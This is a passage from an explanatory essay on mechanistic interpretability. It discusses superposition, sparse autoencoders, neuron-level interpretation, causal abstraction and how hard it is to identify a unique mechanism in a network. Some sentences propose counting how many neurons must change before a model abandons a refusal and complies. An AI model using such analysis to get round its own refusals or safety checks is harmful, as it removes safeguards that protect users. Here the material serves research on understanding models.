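Larger networks have much more room for features. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If k other features are present at full strength, the typical error in reading one feature is about √(k/1000), which is 0.1 for ten other features and 0.5 for 250. Superposition therefore works well when only a few features are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences.

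Small networks do this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that Anthropic trained to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network packed several into the same neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features because the features lie at an angle to the neurons, even though there are as many neurons as features.

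### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, the obvious remedy is to find their directions and describe the network in terms of those instead. The standard tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a common version, which works like this:

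1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Heap and colleagues used 100 million pieces of text.
2. Convert each list of activations into a much longer list, in this case 64 times as long. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature.
3. Keep the 32 largest entries and set the rest to zero.
4. Try to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions that belong to the surviving entries.
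5. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to make the rebuilt activations more accurate, and repeat.
6. Collect the texts on which each candidate feature is most active, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

Given enough examples from the two-neuron network above, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the three directions and identify raw activations of −0.5 and 0.87 as feature 2. In real models, the method produced a great many features with recognisable meanings, but it also had several kinds of problems.

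Researchers choose the length of the longer list, called the dictionary, and the features depend on that choice. A feature for cars in a small dictionary might split into features for sports cars, taxis and vans in a larger one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of features as a "knob" that gives a coarser or finer view of the model. This splitting is fairly harmless, because "car" and "taxi" can both be correct descriptions.

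A related problem, called absorption, is worse. Suppose a model represents both that a word begins with A and that it concerns Asia. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs both features for the word "Asia". If its Asia feature also covers "begins with A", it needs only that one, which leaves room for another feature among the 32. The feature labelled "begins with A" then stays off for "Asia", so its label is wrong, and researchers can't discover the error by reading only the texts that activate the feature.

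The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of about 131,000 features learned for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared in both runs. An older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features across runs than the version described above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

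Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores differ between trained and untrained networks. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks. A language model described each feature, then tried to identify, from the description alone, passages in which the words that activate the feature were correctly marked. In the larger models, the scores for random networks came close to those for trained ones. As a control, they also fed a trained model noise in place of each word, and the scores were near chance.

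A random network can contain intelligible features because text is already full of patterns, and random multiplication can preserve many of them. Most features from the random networks responded to a single word or a few words in every layer, whereas features from the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the features. We might learn nothing about what training produced from a feature that activates for "Texas", but a feature that activates for a planned rhyme is much harder to get from random weights.

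### Neurons again

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature had appeared to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. InceptionV1's last layer was full of neurons that were hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames the network's design. With later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

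That is close to an experiment in Woodward's sense. If lack of room had made the neurons respond to unrelated things, they should have kept doing so when the amount of room stayed the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had one neuron for cars in general where larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

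The evidence for language models is less firm. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative.) In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In another study that year, a human rater gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

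The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress on one test. In the OpenAI project, one language model wrote a description of when a neuron activates, another used the description to predict the neuron's activations across a text, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched. A neuron with a perfectly sensible job would fail if the description was poor. The 2026 figure asks whether the things that activate a pole belong together, and the answer depends on several choices:

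- **How weak an activation counts.** One neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job.
- **What counts as one thing.** Similar idioms in two languages could be one job or two.
- **What the tool looks at.** Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

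Cammarata acknowledges that a single score should not be given much weight. The proposed explanation for most of the remaining oddities is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops related branches during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Watching the branches appear in order during training is good evidence that a neuron followed such a path. A plausible story told afterwards is not, because a sufficiently imaginative person can find a path between almost any two topics.

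A high share of poles that respond to only one feature does not by itself rule out superposition. In the two-neuron example of superposition, the positive pole of neuron 1 responds only to feature 1, while one pole of neuron 2 responds only to feature 2 and the other only to feature 3. Three of the four poles therefore respond to a single feature, although the network has more features than neurons.

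Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on judgments of likeness in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. In one experiment they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen blocks, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and used these connections to sort its activity into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, for instance, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

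They then had language models write descriptions of the neurons and tested those descriptions. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and put back activations predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion pieces of text. A description that fitted the known examples by accident would be unlikely to pass this last test. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

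In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how neurons affect a language model's output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. They interpreted these lists with the J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

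Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show how varied the inputs that activate a neuron are, and explaining a decision requires knowing why the neuron was active as well as what it added. The J-lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in a text can corrupt it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a fact spread across many neurons can still be readable.

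### Doubts about the new results

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the figure of 92.2 per cent came from one model, and ran a similar test on 23 open models. Each had to keep enough neurons on each piece of text to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the *number* needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The result for Goodfire's model also looks weaker when one includes a block that every piece of text passes through and that Tigges and colleagues had left alone. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons.

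Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one clear function, but there may be too many for anyone to use in an explanation. However, the test counts neurons that matter to the predictions as a whole, and far fewer may matter to one particular contrast. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

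A second worry concerns the choice of texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that descriptions of neurons need testing on gibberish, on patterns the model first encounters in its prompt, and on prompts meant to trick it into misbehaving. People most want explanations for strange behaviour, and a neuron may play a different role in a strange prompt than in ordinary prose. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* disputes the result even for ordinary text, reporting that neurons strongly linked to one concept are consistently polysemantic. It also finds that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation. Part of this disagreement may stem from the weak activations that Goodfire's researchers discount.

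Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the middle position that language models use something like superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. The running total has to carry information between all the layers, so there is much more pressure to compress it. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and the superposition hypothesis could still be correct about the running total.

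It may be wrong to identify features with directions in a model's activations. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should give more of that concept. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks separately but towards an unrelated task when added together. He had to search for these vectors, so they may be rare in ordinary use, but they show that a label on a direction needs testing at more than one strength.

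### One decomposition or several

Much of this argument assumes that a network has one correct set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* calls this assumption the One True Decomposition and rejects it. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. On this pluralist view, someone who wants to control a model's output may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Feature splitting is then not an anomaly, because decompositions at different levels of detail can be expected to differ.

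A causal realist can accept a good deal of this. The toy network shows how much. Instead of neurons A and B, one could describe it by their sum, S = A + B, and their difference, D = A − B. The score then becomes

> 2A − 3B + 0.5 = 2.5D − 0.5S + 0.5

For the refused applicant, S is 2 and D is 0, so the score is still −0.5. The new description gives the right score for every applicant, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

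There is still a reason to prefer A and B, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. The network turns negative totals into zero separately for A and for B, so A can switch off while B still follows its own rule. S and D have no separate rules, because both change whenever either neuron switches on or off. Since one can disrupt either neuron's rule without changing the other's, A and B are the better parts by the standard of Pearl's models.

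The same reasoning gives no such preference in the running total, where layers mainly add numbers and no step treats the positions in the list one by one. One set of axes there is about as good as another until a later part of the network reads from it, and different parts may read along different axes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a model stores each animal as a mixture of size, diet and habitat. One later neuron might read off the size, and another might respond only to the mixture that represents an elephant. "Large" and "elephant" would then both be real difference-makers, but a dictionary that added up an elephant part and a large part would count the size twice.

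A realist can therefore accept more than one decomposition of a network, provided that each implies claims about what would happen under interventions, and that those claims are true or false regardless of anyone's purpose. This limits the pluralist's defence of autoencoders. Someone may have a reason to split "car" into "taxi" and "van", but nobody has such a reason for choosing a random seed. When two seeds yield dictionaries that share 30 per cent of their features, either their predictions about interventions are compatible, which somebody would have to show, or at least one dictionary is wrong about the network. Pluralism doesn't excuse absorption either, because a label that is false of "Asia" is false for every user.

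### What a part is and what it stands for

People also misunderstand one another because "feature" has two meanings. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, or something in the input, such as a curve or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. In the written word "fire", the ink is the vehicle and burning is the content.

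Whether a network has parts is a question about vehicles. Causal effects depend on vehicles, so an experimenter can switch off a neuron and measure what changes without knowing what the neuron represents. A successful ablation therefore doesn't settle whether the parts are intelligible, which is largely a question about contents. Suppose that in the lender's training records, nearly everyone whose debts exceed half of their income has also missed a payment, and that a neuron receives both facts. If switching it off gets a rejected applicant the loan, the neuron has a causal role in the decision, but it could represent heavy debt, missed payments or bad prospects in general. An experimenter could narrow this down by varying debts and missed payments separately to see when the neuron activates, then checking whether later layers use its output in a way that fits one interpretation better than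 the others.

The John neuron illustrates the distinction between vehicle and content. Everyone can agree that the vehicle is a single neuron with a known effect. Its content is a strange mixture of software and scripture if we go by what activates it, but a name if we go by its effect. Philosophers still disagree about whether content depends on a vehicle's causes, its effects or both, so some of the dispute over how many neurons are polysemantic is a dispute about what determines content. A causal realist can give the same explanation whichever theory is right: these prompts activate the neuron, and the neuron makes "John" more likely.

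### What would settle it

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the figure of 90 per cent. For such a study to be persuasive, somebody other than Goodfire should fix the thresholds in advance, and the people or models that judge whether two activations belong together should not know where the examples came from. They should judge neurons, autoencoder features and random directions from the same model, along with neurons from a copy with random weights. If random directions also seemed to have one main job most of the time, the judges would be too generous. The texts should include the odd ones that testingthewaters lists, as well as weak activations, with the results for strong and weak ones kept apart.

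Agreement about labels would not show that neurons are the parts a mechanist needs. Descriptions of neurons should also predict how switching those neurons off affects other neurons and the output, and should do so better than descriptions of the same number of autoencoder features from the same model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These tests of steering and detection do not compare whole explanations.

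The most useful experiment would be to take a decision that people want explained, such as a refusal, and count how many neurons have to change before the model complies. If a hundred or so are enough, as in the grammar task, and their descriptions predict the effect of changing each one, then the refusal has intelligible parts in the same sense that the nerve impulse does. If it takes tens of thousands, no one could follow the refusal even if each neuron had a single clear job, unless the neurons fall into larger groups that people can also describe.

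## Whether experiments can single out one mechanism

Two research teams using the same tests might trace a model's refusal to different sets of a hundred neurons, each neuron with a clear role. A causal realist expects there to be a fact about which mechanism produced the refusal, but the available experiments may not reveal it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with their assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the term to explanations and asked whether the tests that interpretability researchers use ever rule out all but one explanation.

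### Two ways to compute the same decision

A single neuron cannot compute the rule that approves only applicants with exactly one of two existing loans, A and B, but a network with a middle layer can. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". One algorithm for it checks whether the applicant has at least one of the loans and whether they have both, then approves them if only the first is true. Another checks for A without B and for B without A, and approves the applicant if it finds either.

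| Loans | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The two algorithms make the same decision about every applicant and differ only in their intermediate steps, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them on different applicants.

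Here is a small network that computes XOR, where A and B are 1 if the applicant has that loan and 0 if not:

> X = A + B  
> Y = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative  
> approve if X − 2Y is above 0.5

An applicant with one loan scores 1 − 0 = 1, and an applicant with both scores 2 − 2 = 0. X is above 0.5 for anyone with at least one loan, and Y is above 0.5 only for someone with both, so the network seems to use "A or B, but not both". Causal abstraction is a way to test this.

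### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In the version that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2019, one assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, possibly leaving some neurons out, and gives a rule for translating each group's activations into a value of the variable. For every intervention on these groups that has a counterpart in the algorithm, it must then be true that

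> translation of the network's state after the intervention = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in a separate group of neurons. Researchers therefore often redescribe the activations first, for instance by rotating the axes, much as one might describe two neurons by their sum and difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, allow such redescription in their account of what it takes for a brain or a network to implement an algorithm. Their example is a network trained to classify two pairs of objects as alike if both contain matching objects or neither does. Researchers could not match groups of neurons directly to an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, but they found a match after rotating the axes.

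A drawback of redescription is that an exact match under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Beckers and Halpern's separate groups were meant to supply that information.

Researchers usually test for causal abstraction with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but give the neurons for one variable the activations they have on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs agree.

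The XOR network has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs of inputs. Suppose X stands for "A or B". If an applicant with both loans is given the X value of someone with one loan, his score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the network refuses him. The algorithm also refuses him, because "both" is still 1. The outputs agree for all 16 pairs, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. The same is true if Y stands for "both".

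If X stands for "A without B" instead, the outputs agree for only 10 of the 16 pairs. For example, an applicant with no loans who gets the X of someone with only B scores 1, and the network approves him, but the other algorithm would refuse him. No other translation could fix this, because the network has the same activations for "A only" and "B only", which that algorithm must distinguish. In this case, the experiment rules out an algorithm that testing on applicants could not have ruled out.

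### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and called the circuit perfect if what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they then counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. The average was about 536 per circuit, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

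They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

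These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of these readings are identical for every neuron before the output and differ only on whether the output uses both of the neurons that feed it or only one. Changing the neuron that may be unused would be a good way to find out. Other readings differ more seriously, because a neuron's meaning depends on where the line between 0 and 1 is drawn. One neuron means "not both" if the line falls just below an activation of zero and "neither" if it falls at 0.32, and its neighbour has the other meaning in each case. X in the toy network is ambiguous in the same way, because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It means "A or B" if the line is at 0.5 and "both" if the line is at 1.5.

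Deleting everything outside a circuit can also hide what the whole network does. Suppose the toy network has two more neurons, U for "A without B" and V for "B without A", and approves an applicant if X − 2Y + U + V is above 0.5. The network still computes XOR without U and V, and it also does so without X and Y, by a different algorithm. Each half is a perfect circuit, but there is still a fact about which algorithm the whole network uses, because it uses both at once.

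An interchange intervention on the intact network shows this. If an applicant with only loan A is given the value of X from an applicant with no loans, his score is 0 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the network still approves him, whereas "A or B, but not both" would refuse him. With X standing for "A or B", the accuracy is now 14 out of 16. The 159 perfect placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed interventions like this one. Some of them may differ only in where they place the same algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues found perfect placements for two different algorithms in one network.

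### Any algorithm in any network

Allowing redescriptions makes the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on the map used to redescribe the activations, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though perhaps an endless one, as texts do.
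- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The original XOR network fails the second condition, since "A only" and "B only" produce the same activations. But training hardly ever produces exactly equal weights. Suppose the weight on loan B in X is 1.01, so that the two cases differ slightly. A map can now give each of the four kinds of applicant two code numbers, one for "A without B" and one for "B without A". Swapping codes between applicants gives 16 combinations. Four of them are the network's ordinary states, and the other 12 occur only when someone intervenes. The map has to turn each of those 12 into activations, but there is no limit on which ones. Whoever builds the map can therefore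 pick activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the algorithm that failed before now scores 100 per cent.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps instead of constructing them by hand. They used Pythia language models on the task of naming who receives something, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

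However, the maps' accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training. For one algorithm in the task with two pairs of objects, even flexible maps stayed at about 50 per cent, so a map that must exist in theory may be hard to find. Results for linear maps, which only mix the activations by multiplying and adding, were more sensible, with accuracy rising roughly as the model itself learned the task.

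### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states on, off, on, off. A rock warming in the sun also passes through four different physical states. If we label the first and third "on" and the second and fourth "off", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton. If implementing a computation takes only this kind of labeling, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from the claim that it implements one.

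Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires much more. As Geiger and colleagues describe his account, an automaton's state has several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations among them must match. Labels assigned to a rock afterwards don't show what it would have done in a different state. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers could grant this, because a trace leaves out what would have happened otherwise.

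Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger form of Putnam's argument. Chalmers's requirements do not block this stronger form, because the matching covers separate variables and what would happen under interventions. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem matches to it, since the map would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such description is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

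A causal realist can reject even the minimal sense. Woodward requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable in question. When a map selects activations because they lead to a particular output, intervening through it is like seeding the clouds whenever one moves a barometer's needle to "storm". Storms would follow the needle, but the needle would not cause them. It is hard to turn this objection into a rule that excludes bad maps without also excluding the ones researchers need.

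### Why linear maps are not enough

Many researchers allow only linear maps. One reason for this restriction is that a later layer begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results, so it can easily use information stored linearly. The theorem about unrestricted maps no longer applies. But some networks store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

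Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but that no other part of the model uses. Let g be this neuron's activation, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be the activation that controls the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Every sentence has a singular subject, with n = −1.

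A linear map can describe the same state by g and n − g instead of by g and n. For a sentence about a man, g and n are both −1, so n − g is 0. If an experimenter changes g to 1 and holds n − g at 0, n also becomes 1, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The subject's sex seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses it that way. Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

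They then found parasite features in real models without adding any neurons. In Pythia-1b, a linear map made the subject's sex appear to control the verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a linear map to find an apparent "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The model correctly answers 91 to 27 + 64, a sum with a carry. Replacing the variable's value with the one it has for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81, and interventions through the map usually had the predicted effect. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Addition evidently depended little on the supposed carry variable, though other parts of the model could have compensated for its loss.

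The geometry also helped identify the parasites. In both tasks, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the researchers could align the two. Right angles are only a warning sign, since related directions need not coincide. But together with the deletion test, they made a good case against the carry variable, which interchange intervention accuracy alone would have supported.

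A circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe suggests a better restriction than linearity. One variable records whether the first pair of objects match, but nothing uses it. Another variable computes the final answer directly from all four objects. One can still redescribe the circuit as comparing each pair separately and then comparing the results. But to "set" the first comparison under this description, one also has to replace the rule that produces the final answer. In Pearl's models, one can disrupt a part's rule and leave the others alone, so by that standard the redescription does not pick out the circuit's parts. This standard gives less guidance about a language model's running total.

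### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this for a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words that ranged from rare to very common.

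The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and the ones for rarer words were larger. These differences do not establish that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism, because circuits extracted with one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from rare and common words were also interchangeable. Even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency gave different circuits.

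Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method draws samples from a large set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised pairing after the other. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

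This is good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. It does not show which algorithm the models use for copying, and the study did not look for differences within components or between positions in the text. The results also depended on testing circuits with only the connections the method had selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

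### Every subset of twelve neurons

In Cammarata's essay on neurons, the model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed its answer to "Simba", the film's hero, and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 91 per cent. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group an experimenter needs, and whether different neurons would work as well.

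Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with the same two-step structure, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step, whose answer here is France. He counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate answer, France, above the correct one, Paris. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he could test all of them.

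| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest set that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping set, range over questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping sets that share no neurons | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The chosen groups also worked on rewordings of the same question but had much less effect on other questions.

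Yavuz found that the neurons' combined effect was roughly the sum of their individual effects, so the last row of the table does not establish that there are rival mechanisms. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 2.5, and six neurons can each reduce that margin by 1. Any three of them are enough to flip the answer, so there are 20 smallest sets that flip it, and ten pairs of these sets have no neuron in common. Yet all of these sets belong to one mechanism, in which six neurons each contribute a little. If the margin were 5.5, the answer would flip only if all six changed.

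Yavuz's results are consistent with this. The full group of neurons flipped the answer on 28 questions. Sets with no neurons in common existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the other 13. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs testing on new data. He also identified the separate sets by their effect on the margin, without checking what the models would write. The results cover only the 12 neurons he chose for each question.

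A separate experiment showed how misleading ablation can be. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and found that ablating 12 neurons by setting them to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Ablating random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, he seemed to have found neurons that help the model identify capitals.

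But replacing these neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons were about equally active whatever the question, so setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. There was no sign that they carried information about particular cities. Comparing them only with random neurons would not have revealed this. The results for two-step questions were more mixed, because copying activations from unrelated two-step questions also greatly reduced the models' preference for the right answer. Part of the effect on those questions was therefore general disruption too.

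### Redundancy, assumptions and control

Some of the apparent rivalry comes from redundancy in the mechanism itself. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main heads that name the recipient in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. A backup head is part of the mechanism, just as a second kidney is part of the body's filtering system, so an explanation should describe all the alternatives and how they combine. This reply works well for the enlarged XOR network and the copying circuits, but not for models with random weights, because nobody thinks those models contain a redundant mechanism for naming the recipient.

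Assumptions can also narrow the possible explanations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that data can identify a causal abstraction if, roughly, many low-level variables act through a few shared factors. Whether a large network meets that condition is a separate question. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions openly. In activation patching, for example, they assume that their chosen components account for every causal path and that a patch does not activate a normally dormant path. Stating these assumptions is useful because most of them can be tested, at least in part.

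Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring several kinds of evidence, and the later studies support this. Deleting dimensions showed that the carry variable was false, and using activations from other questions showed that the neurons' apparent link to capitals was misleading. Preferring the smallest circuit would not have been a good substitute for these tests, because an extra component does not make an explanation false.

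Another option is to ask only for prediction and control, rather than a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to stop a model from refusing harmless requests can use any account that reliably shows her how. If this standard requires prediction beyond the cases already tested, it still excludes many of the explanations that causal realists want to reject. The flexible maps, for example, controlled random networks perfectly on the sentences they had learned but failed on new names.

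Showing that a variable can control a model's answers is a weaker standard than showing that it normally contributes to them. A parasite feature lets an experimenter change a model's answers, just as seeding clouds brings rain. But the refused applicant needs to know whether the variable in an explanation contributed to the refusal when nobody was intervening.

### What would settle it

A method for finding mechanisms needs testing on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each algorithm and tested whether they could tell which networks shared an algorithm by comparing their activations.

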